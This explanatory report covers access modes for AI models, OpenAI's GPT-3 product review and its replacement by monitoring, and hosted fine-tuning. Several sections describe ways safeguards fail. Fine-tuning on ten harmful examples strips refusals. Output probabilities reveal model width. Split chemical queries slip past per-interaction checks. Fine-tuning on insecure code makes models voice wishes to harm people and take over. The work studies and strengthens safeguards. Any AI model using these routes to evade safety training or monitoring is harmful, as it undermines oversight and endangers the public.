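# Conditions for wider access to AI fine-tuning, product integration and model internals

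## What deeper access to a model means and why it carries more risk

An AI language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are produced by training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Most companies that build the most capable models keep the file on their own servers and let outsiders use the model over the internet.

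AI developers have many options between fully "open" and fully "closed" models. A developer that keeps its weights private can still let a software firm build the model into an app, let a customer retrain it on the customer's own documents, or let a university group study its internal calculations. Each of these is an access mode, a way of interacting with the model. An access condition is a requirement someone must meet to get or keep access to a mode. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide each decision about access into which part of the model it covers, what a person may do with that part, and which group the person belongs to. For example, a developer might let a government safety institute retrain a model but not let the general public do so.

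### Five access modes

Prompting means sending a model an input and reading its output, as when a student pastes in a page of a textbook and asks for a summary. Programs can also prompt a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. A researcher can use an API to put ten thousand test questions to a model overnight.

Product integration means building the model into software that other people use. Suppose a tutoring company adds a maths helper to its website. When a pupil types in a question, the company's code adds its own instructions, sends both to the model, and passes the answer back to the pupil. The model's developer has an agreement with the company but not with the pupil.

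Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on two thousand old contracts to get drafts in its house style. On a hosted service, the firm uploads the contracts, and the developer runs the training and keeps the altered weights on its own machines. The firm then prompts the new version through the API.

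A model's internals are its weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values that each layer produces as the model works through a prompt. Gradients are computed during training and measure how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. A researcher might record the activations while the model processes a list of true and false sentences, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the true sentences from the false ones using only the activations.

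Downloading a model's weights gives the user the file itself. If anyone can download the weights, the model is called open-weight. A hobbyist can run a small open-weight model on a laptop with no internet connection, but not everyone can afford the hardware to run a large one, even if the download is free. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the graphics processors needed to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally at $200,000 or more.

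Researchers need finer distinctions than these. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted what researchers do with models into five categories:

- Sampling is prompting in an automated way. It can include seeing the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word fragment, or token, and choosing the rule that picks one.
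- Fine-tuning runs from training on plain examples to training with the researcher's own measure of error, or with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a reward signal.
- Inspecting is looking at weights, activations or gradients without changing them.
- Modifying is changing internal values in place. In an ablation, for example, the researcher sets part of the model to zero and watches what happens to its behaviour.
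- "Meta" access covers what surrounds the model, such as its training data, copies saved at earlier stages of training, sibling models of other sizes, and facts about its architecture.

Product integration has no place in the scheme, because Bucknall and Trager were asking what researchers need.

A second set of terms comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses them to describe how much access an auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and study outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also gets some internal information, and with white-box access, the auditor can see and change everything. The paper adds an intermediate case, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. Some later work builds on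 these terms, including a proposal for three levels of access for outside evaluators in Europe.

### Structured access

The theory behind most of this comes from Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford. When Shevlane (2022) wrote *Structured Access*, the debate about responsible AI publication was mostly about which information a laboratory should release and which it should withhold. He pointed out that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. Under this arrangement, called structured access, people use or study a model through a controlled interface and never receive a copy.

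He argues against relying on selective release because no amount of information enables only good uses. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, offensive replies included. Information is also easy to pass on, and whoever releases it cannot take it back.

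Structured access relies on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are technical, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its outputs, and others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could try to remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its users and turn away anyone who plans to do diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls.

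Use controls do not last long on their own, because people can get around them by modifying or copying the model. Suppose a developer uses a software control, training a model to refuse requests for malicious code, and then publishes the weights. A user can retrain the model until the refusals disappear. If the developer has also published the training code and data, a user can rerun the training without the penalty for unsafe answers. The developer might instead use a procedural control and send the weights only to people it has vetted, but any of them can pass the file to someone it has not vetted.

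Hosting a model closes off at least the simple form of both routes, because the user has no file to alter or pass on. It also lets the developer monitor how people use the model and later block an account, tighten a rule, or switch off a capability that turns out to be harmful. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter summary of Shevlane's argument, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, they are already irreversible. Withdrawing hosted access ends future use but does not remove what a user has already saved.

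Downloaded copies of a model can, in theory, be protected. Shevlane describes networks designed to perform badly if anyone changes their weights, and encrypted weights that work only with a secret key. But he calls such protection an uphill struggle and recommends it mainly where a hosted model is unsuitable, as in a self-driving car that cannot rely on a connection.

Shevlane thought the practice immature and wanted to improve it in two ways. The first was to give outside researchers deeper access. OpenAI had already added fine-tuning to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Shevlane wanted laboratories to go further, for instance by letting researchers submit code to run on a private model and sending back only the results, or by giving researchers logins with deeper access than customers have. The second was to improve the rules governing the interface. OpenAI alone decided which uses of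 GPT-3 were acceptable. A neutral third party could take over such decisions, or governments could ban some applications and require that outsiders be able to study widely used models.

He presented the two together without making one conditional on the other. But it is a small step from there to conditional access, because who decides and who checks matters more as access deepens. Bucknall and Trager take that step in proposing "differentiated access", which requires researchers to establish more trust before they use more sensitive modes of access. Researchers might do this by signing a confidentiality agreement or showing that their security is adequate, and a board independent of the company's own research would weigh each project.

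One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the hands of AI companies. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives nobody a say in what the others do, so if the aim is collective control, open release may even undermine it. He also doubts that free availability benefits the weak most, since an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane shows that open release and democratic control are different things, but he gives no reason to trust a company's own judgement about access. For that, he relies on a wider framework of rules, most of which did not exist when he wrote.

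### Where the added risk comes from

Deeper access can let a user remove a model's safeguards, meaning its refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring and account enforcement. Refusal training is in the weights, so fine-tuning can remove it. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they stay in place after a customer fine-tunes a hosted model. Somebody who downloads the weights can retrain away the refusals and run the model without the other safeguards. Experiments have stripped refusals from both hosted and downloaded models, but according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), doing so is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also override guardrails.

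A separate danger is that the user learns enough to copy the model. Even the probabilities attached to its outputs can reveal the width of its network. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get one score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary, where *V* is much larger than *h*. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions. Someone who collects more than *h* full lists can find *h*, which is the network's width, by calculating how many independent directions they span. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the security risks of grey-box access.

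Knowing a model's width is far from enough to copy it, but its activations reveal much more. Bucknall and Trager warn that a user with comprehensive access to activations can infer the approximate weights without much difficulty. Prompting alone already allows imitation, in which someone fine-tunes a weaker model on a stronger one's answers to cheaply reproduce some of its abilities. Companies have a commercial reason to dislike copying and imitation. Both also create a safety risk, because none of the controls on the original apply to a copy or a good enough imitation.

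With deeper access, the developer may also lose the ability to see how people use the model or to reverse its decision to grant access. It loses both when people download the weights. Kembery and colleagues observe that a release meant to promote openness can leave everyone less informed about who is using a model and for what, and so less prepared for accidents or misuse. A website that hosts the weights can remove them, which limits new downloads but does not affect existing copies. Oversight can also fall short when a company runs the model as a service. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the company has to keep up with heavy traffic, that interventions can be ineffective, and that close monitoring raises privacy concerns.

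### Why the modes do not form a ladder

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges access on a single line with six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted, API and downloadable access to fully open. This improved on "open or closed" and works reasonably well for describing how much of a system a developer has released, but it can mislead as a guide to risk. Kembery and colleagues caution that describing access as a spectrum suggests that what people can do with a model grows in step with access, and in the same way across different fields, when neither is necessarily true.

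Product integration is the clearest exception. The tutoring company has the same technical access as any programmer with an API account. It sends text and gets text back, and learns nothing about the weights. But its single account may carry questions from a hundred thousand pupils, and the developer knows little about them. Unless the company passes on some identifier for each user, the developer cannot tell an abusive user from the rest, and blocking the account cuts off everyone.

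A well-designed product also lets people use a model without technical skill, whether they intend good or harm. Solaiman and colleagues cite deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on top of image-generating models. People have used these apps to make intimate images of others without consent, and both the users and the victims have included minors. An interface can also leave users with no way to know what filters or instructions sit between them and the model.

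A product can also narrow what a model does. Shevlane describes a maths chatbot built on GPT-3 whose code places each question below a few worked examples. In one of these, a question about politics gets the reply that the bot only discusses mathematics. The model's developer can see these templates in the traffic and could notice if the product drifted from its stated purpose. Risk therefore depends on the product, so OpenAI at first reviewed GPT-3 applications before launch.

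A researcher who reads activations through a remote interface has much deeper technical access than the maths bot, but this involves only one person, whose name the developer knows, and no public audience. Fine-tuning is hard to place in any ranking of access levels. Casper and colleagues list it with white-box techniques, yet a customer of a fine-tuning service changes the weights without seeing them. A researcher can likewise run an ablation without knowing the values it removes.

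| Access mode | What the user controls | What the developer still sees | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input, and sometimes how the model picks its words | Prompts, outputs and the account behind them | Yes, by blocking the account |
| Product integration | The interface, the instructions around each prompt, and who the end users are | Traffic from the product; end users only as far as its maker identifies them | Yes, but every user of the product loses access at once |
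| Fine-tuning on a hosted service | The training examples, and through them the model's behaviour | The training data, the altered model and its later use | Yes, by switching off the altered model; the customer keeps the dataset |
| Reading internals remotely | Which values to record and what to compute from them | The requests or code, and the results it sends back | Yes for future requests; the user keeps earlier results |
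| Downloading weights | Everything, including whether any safeguard runs | Nothing, once the copy runs on the user's hardware | No |

A condition that works for one row may be useless for another. Checking training data makes sense for fine-tuning but is irrelevant to a chatbot's end users. A confidentiality agreement can bind a dozen researchers, but no one could enforce it against everyone who downloads a model file.

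### What refusing access costs

A developer could avoid most of these risks by allowing only prompting, but research would be the first to suffer. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, 14 used models from the researchers' own organisation, nine used openly available ones, two used a mixture, and none relied on an API alone. Seven of the interviewees, all based primarily in academia, said access was a main factor in whether a project went ahead. One interviewee had no practical way to fine-tune models and so could not study how they respond to it.

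Those interviews date from 2023, when some of the behaviours that people wanted to study barely appeared in models they could download. That gap has since narrowed, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. An outside group can now do serious interpretability work on a strong model without anyone's permission. It still cannot do that work on a closed model that millions of people use, which may have faults that open models don't share.

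Limited access also makes faults easier to miss. Outsiders used to be able to find problems by building systems comparable to industry's. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic laboratories produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, so academics now depend on companies for much of what they study. The companies test their own products, but customers find the risks hard to judge and may not reward the firm that tests most carefully. Charnock and colleagues add that outside evaluators with shallow access are more likely to miss a dangerous capability, which makes a clean result from black-box testing weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

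Refusing deeper access also prevents useful applications. A group that wants a model to work well in a language with few speakers may need to fine-tune it. Kembery and colleagues use this case to show how a seemingly neutral restriction can harm some users much more than others. They also concede that much of the argument on both sides rests on theoretical harms and benefits, because there is little hard evidence about what each access mode adds.

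Given this uncertainty, there is a case for starting with modes of access that a developer can withdraw. A company that refuses fine-tuning this year can offer it next year, but it cannot recall weights it has published. However, if today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, as Kembery and colleagues suggest may happen, waiting would miss the safest time for outsiders to learn how these systems fail.

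## Building products on GPT-3: approval before launch and what replaced it

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI launched an API that let software firms build GPT-3 into their products, while OpenAI kept the weights and could withdraw access. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for research, most small firms could not afford to run so large a model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it hosted the model. The company could not predict everything people would build, so it thought it safer to start with a private beta, a trial limited to users it had accepted, and "broaden access over time". It did not say what it would need to see before widening access.

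### The production review

Joining the beta let a developer experiment with GPT-3, but an application also had to pass a production review before it could go live. OpenAI's reviewers considered questions such as these:

- Does OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who are the end users?

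An open-ended application lets people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. OpenAI considered such applications especially easy to misuse. For example, a text box that drafts newsletters can also produce spam. A developer could make an application safer by having a person check the outputs, limiting who could use it, filtering the text, capping the text's length, or restricting the topics.

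OpenAI also sorted uses into three groups, as Shevlane describes. It treated some as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and disallowed others, such as spam. It judged the rest, including tools for writing social media posts, case by case. The company wanted to stop developers from building chatbots that would talk about anything, but its documentation indicated that a bot like the maths one described earlier would probably be acceptable.

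Even a narrow product needed its own approval. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, describes an app that answers questions only from a file of answers its maker supplied. The app fell into a category called "Almost-always approvable", but approval was not guaranteed.

To apply, developers filled in OpenAI's Pre-Launch Review form, giving the maximum length of a user's input and of the model's output, the intended users, and the planned safeguards. They also had to record a short video of each feature and include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI aimed to reply within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

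Some developers found the rules hard to follow. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a staff member wrote that open-ended chatbots were not allowed. Another participant then quoted guidelines under which OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots with very strict limits on their topics. In a second thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that the rules had changed halfway through a project and now prohibited it.

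That developer also questioned the reasons for the rules. Someone replied that the dangers included false medical information and encouragement of self-harm. The developer answered that a game character posed little such risk, yet the guidelines banned certain topics in every setting. Another participant had built a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters and was shocked when it generated the statement that using a racist word was not racist. The guidelines may have been too blunt, but an unfiltered GPT-3 could produce replies unsuitable for a product.

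### Loosening the rules, 2021 to 2022

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), the company still reviewed every application. It required developers to add safety measures before launch, such as verifying users, having a person check outputs, or limiting how often someone could send requests. OpenAI had also built a filter that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and set it cautiously, accepting that it would flag more harmless text.

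On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting with GPT-3 at once. OpenAI (2021) said its progress with safeguards had made this possible, citing models that followed instructions better and a free content filter for developers. OpenAI still had to review and approve products built on GPT-3 before they could launch to the public.

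OpenAI phased out approval before launch during 2022, less than two and a half years after introducing it. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) gives the dates. On 9 March, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines under the name "App Review" and replaced the long form with a simplified one. From 25 October, developers could launch as soon as they submitted the form, provided their application followed the policies and, as OpenAI's App Registration form specified, sent an ID for each end user. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations using automated and manual monitoring.

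The change got more attention in March 2023, when OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the end of pre-launch review among several changes made in response to developers' feedback. Snapchat's My AI, a friendly, customisable chatbot, was one of the first products on the new API. The GPT-3 guidelines had set a very high bar for friendship bots that could discuss any topic.

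### The evidence for loosening them

In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson said OpenAI ended the review because it had approved "the overwhelming majority" of applications and its monitoring had "significantly improved" over the previous year. The spokesperson gave no figures for either claim.

A high approval rate could mean that the review was unnecessary or that it was working. Developers had to confirm that they had read the guidelines before they applied, so someone planning a spam tool had little reason to fill in the form. Others may have added filters or narrowed their product to get approved. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many applications OpenAI rejected or changed, and how many approved products later caused trouble. To judge the monitoring, they would need an estimate of how much misuse it missed.

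OpenAI also had commercial reasons to drop the review. TechCrunch noted that an automated system would, in theory, let OpenAI approve more applications, and that the company was under growing pressure to make a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. These commercial reasons make the missing figures matter more, though they don't mean the safety reasons were false.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the most detailed public account of what the company had learned. The company had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It admitted acting more slowly where it had no clear policy.

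OpenAI limited how much text an application could generate at once because people running influence campaigns had previously written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger. Reviewers had been asking developers to justify outputs above the default length, so at least one of their checks seems to have done little good.

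This is a good argument for adjusting conditions as evidence comes in, since OpenAI would probably not have learned it from application forms. But the company did not publish the pilot's numbers or say how many of the hundreds of actors had used approved products. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It had ended the waitlist after "building more confidence" in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. OpenAI had broadened access over time, as it had said it would, but it had set no measurable conditions in advance, so outsiders could not check whether it was ready.

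### Policies, monitoring and user identifiers

Most developers can now launch a product without telling OpenAI what it does. They have to follow the usage policies, which ban uses such as weapons development, spam and real-money gambling. The version that takes effect on 20 November 2026 still requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. OpenAI also requires approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, such as reselling API access. This requirement doesn't cover applications that only use a model to power their own features, such as a tutoring website.

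Parts of the old system survive elsewhere. Databricks, a data company whose customers can use OpenAI models through its platform, requires chat applications to be "grounded or topical", so that users cannot ask the model whatever they like (*OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements*). This is close to the rule that favoured the maths chatbot. OpenAI also reviews apps that developers want to list inside ChatGPT, as it announced in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

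For everything else, OpenAI relies on monitoring. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI can tell from the logs which customer sent a request, but it needs the product maker's help to tell a product's users apart.

That help is a safety identifier, a code that the product maker attaches to every request from the same user. OpenAI advises makers to create the code by hashing the person's username or email address, which means running it through a calculation that always turns the same input into the same string of characters. The string doesn't show OpenAI the username or address itself. For visitors who have not logged in, the maker can send a session identifier instead.

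Suppose one pupil on a tutoring website keeps trying to get instructions for making a poison. With user identifiers, OpenAI can warn the company about that pupil or block the pupil's identifier without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI presents this as a benefit to product makers, because one user's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for the rest.

In the last weeks of registration, developers could launch without approval only if they sent end-user IDs. OpenAI now recommends safety identifiers but does not require them.

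### Requests about biology and chemistry

OpenAI applies its strictest automated checks to requests that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It introduced the current checks with GPT-5. A classifier sorts each request by risk, and OpenAI's response depends on whether it is dealing with a whole organisation or one identified user.

If an organisation repeatedly sends requests that the classifier rates as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

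OpenAI may first withhold the model's answer from an individual user while it runs further checks. The user sees the answer, after a delay, only if it passes. When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken the rules, it blocks that person's identifier. It says it cannot currently unblock identifiers, so a student wrongly flagged over a toxicology assignment would have no simple way to regain access with the same one.

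These checks may block answers that legitimate researchers need, so OpenAI runs a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences. Organisations that meet its criteria can use a less restricted version of its services. Approval in advance has therefore returned for a small group of customers, as it has for some cyber-capable models.

### What review and monitoring each miss

Approval before launch can stop a harmful product before it has any users. A reviewer can reject a proposed tool for writing fake restaurant reviews, whereas monitoring would detect the tool only once someone had started using it. This matters most when a single answer could do serious harm, which is a good reason to check some biology answers before releasing them.

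But a reviewer sees only what the developer describes and records. After approval, the maker of a homework helper might remove its topic limits, or pupils might find a way around them, and the earlier form would show neither. OpenAI therefore never relied on the review alone, and even in 2021 it monitored approved applications for misuse and tested them for weaknesses.

Review also takes staff time for every application. If each one took an hour, a single reviewer could get through 300 in about two months but would need about 15 years for 30,000. Delays can result, as with the review of ChatGPT apps. In the forum thread *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?*, one developer reported waiting almost three months for a rejection. That single complaint may not be typical, but the wait was far longer than the two business days that OpenAI aimed for with GPT-3.

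Monitoring scales much better, and it can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to ask about on a form. Its main weakness is that it depends on product makers, who may have reasons to do less than they could. In another thread, *API Policy Violation Warning*, the developer of an app with thousands of users reported receiving a warning from OpenAI. The developer had not checked every input with OpenAI's moderation tool, because doing so slowed the app down, and thought a fix might take more than 14 days. Another participant suggested adding user identifiers so that OpenAI would be less likely to block the whole account.

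Identifiers work only if each one always stands for the same person. OpenAI receives a code and has little way of telling whether two codes belong to one user. A careless maker might issue a new code at every login, and a blocked user might open a second account with a different email address. OpenAI tells makers to prevent blocked users from returning, and it can cut off an organisation whose users keep breaking the rules. This threat gives makers a reason to cooperate, but cutting off an organisation also removes access for users of its product who followed the rules.

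### Customers whose data OpenAI does not keep

Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. A hospital might want a model to summarise patient records without leaving copies on OpenAI's servers. Such customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. The content stays out of the abuse-monitoring logs, and OpenAI's staff cannot normally review it. OpenAI must approve each customer and may set additional requirements, so some of the customers it can monitor least have passed a check before getting this access.

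Automated checks can still run while the model handles a request. But in the systems OpenAI had been using for these customers, each check covered only one interaction. Someone could ask where to buy a chemical, then how to store it, then how to combine it with another, and each question might look harmless on its own. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to strengthen safeguards across interactions while keeping its promise on data retention.

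Product makers can also end up with less information about suspected violations. OpenAI can send them automatic alerts, but it leaves the standard description blank when a request falls under Zero Data Retention. Some of these alerts include a generated explanation that is available for a limited time. Without one, a company has to rely on its own records, if it kept any, to find out what its user did.

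## Fine-tuning as a paid service: opened, screened and withdrawn

Fine-tuning lets a customer change a hosted model itself, rather than only surround it with instructions and filters. OpenAI sold this service to developers from GPT-3 onwards, and in August 2024 it opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to anyone on a paid plan. Most conditions have applied to the fine-tuning job more than to the customer. Providers screen the training data, test the finished model and monitor its use. OpenAI began to close its service in May 2026.

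### How a hosted job runs

A law firm that wants drafts in its house style first turns its old contracts into training examples. Each example pairs a request, such as "Draft a confidentiality clause for a supplier", with the answer the firm would have wanted. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The firm also keeps some examples out of the training file so that it can later use them to compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

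The firm uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts the job. OpenAI's machines then adjust the weights to make the firm's answers more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let *θ* stand for the original weights and Δ*θ* for the change that training makes. Example *i* consists of standing instructions *s*ᵢ, a user's message *u*ᵢ and the desired answer *a*ᵢ. Training looks for the Δ*θ* that makes this sum over all the examples as small as possible:

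Σ −log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; *θ* + Δ*θ*)

Here *p* is the probability that the altered model assigns to the desired answer. With natural logarithms, an answer with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Answers the model would rarely have given therefore have the most influence on training. The sum includes only the examples in the file, so training doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests unless the file includes examples of refusals.

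Some models also support reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI offered for its reasoning model o4-mini. The customer supplies a way to grade the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each epoch (one full pass through the training file) and keeps the last three. An earlier copy can be better than the final one if the model has started to memorise the examples. Once a model passes OpenAI's safety tests, the customer can send prompts to it through the API using the model's own ID.

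Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to models from several companies, makes a separate copy of the base model that only the customer can use, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). The copy stays on the provider's infrastructure, as OpenAI's altered models do. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending models against harmful training data, concludes that this arrangement makes the provider fully responsible for safety.

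Small firms could afford the service. When GPT-4o fine-tuning launched, it cost $25 per million tokens of training data, with separate charges for using the finished model, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024).

### What a few examples can do

Qi and colleagues tested whether a customer could use such a service to remove a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model from Meta, using its public weights. In the first experiment, they trained each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with a response that complied.

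They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5 before and after training. It also includes a second experiment, in which Qi and colleagues trained the models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers.

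| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2-7b-Chat before | Llama-2-7b-Chat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals and about half of Llama's, and it cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5. The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.

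The results for Alpaca and Dolly are less dramatic but matter to more people, since most customers mean no harm. To explain them, Qi and colleagues suggest that training on new material may cause a model to lose some of what it learned earlier, including its refusals, or that training a model to be more helpful may work against its training to be harmless. They give the example of a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original model's safety training without checking whether it still works.

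These figures are for models from 2023. The scores measure only whether a response broke the usage policies, so a response can earn the top score without containing instructions that would work. Still, the models had stopped refusing, and the test instructions did not overlap with the training examples. Qi and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing and noted that OpenAI might change its defences as a result.

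They also tried mixing refusals into the training file, which a hosted provider could impose on every customer. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. For Alpaca, adding 500 safety examples reduced it from 31.8% to 19.7%, while adding 1,000 reduced it only to 22.1%. Safety improved in each case, but none of the models became as safe as the original.

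### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that have little to do with the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The altered model gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

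Models trained on secure code did not behave like this. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, most of the misbehaviour disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect therefore depended on the setting in which the model learned to write the code as well as on the code's flaws.

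Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked at how common the effect is. They point out that the original study's best-known results came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences that did not lead towards a harmful ending, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model, completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Another model scored the completions for alignment. The researchers compared each model trained on insecure code with a version trained on secure code, to separate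 emergent misalignment from the general degradation that any fine-tuning can cause.

They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. This is good evidence that the effect is not universal, but two runs per model are too few to estimate how often it occurs in the less consistent models.

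The models usually learned most of the task before the misbehaviour appeared. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the last safe copy had learned an average of 93% of the task, and in five of them it had learned at least 90%. Stopping training early therefore looks like a way to avoid the misbehaviour while losing little of the task learning. "Safe" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference from the secure-trained version, so they may have missed a small difference.

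Customers of a hosted service may not be able to stop training before the model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model for a single epoch of about 40 steps, and DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe copy came at step 8. OpenAI saves copies only at the end of an epoch, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

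Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were less successful in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried different training schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. Both studies could be right if a model learns to write insecure code reliably long before it fits its training examples as closely as it can, and the misalignment comes with that last improvement in fit. In that case, a provider could reduce the risk by discouraging customers from training longer than their task requires.

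*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests why the effect spreads. A model trained on all kinds of text represents, among other things, what sort of person wrote a passage. If training on bad answers shifts the model towards representing a malicious or careless author, that could affect its answers on every subject. The paper reports that four unrelated kinds of training data share a small set of directions in the model's activations, and that these directions exist before any fine-tuning.

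Two experiments support the idea that these directions cause the misbehaviour. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%. The company hosting the model could remove the directions during fine-tuning, but a customer who can only upload a file could not.

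### Screening, testing and monitoring

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks, the first of which takes place before training. Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found and invites them to fix the data and try again. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job.

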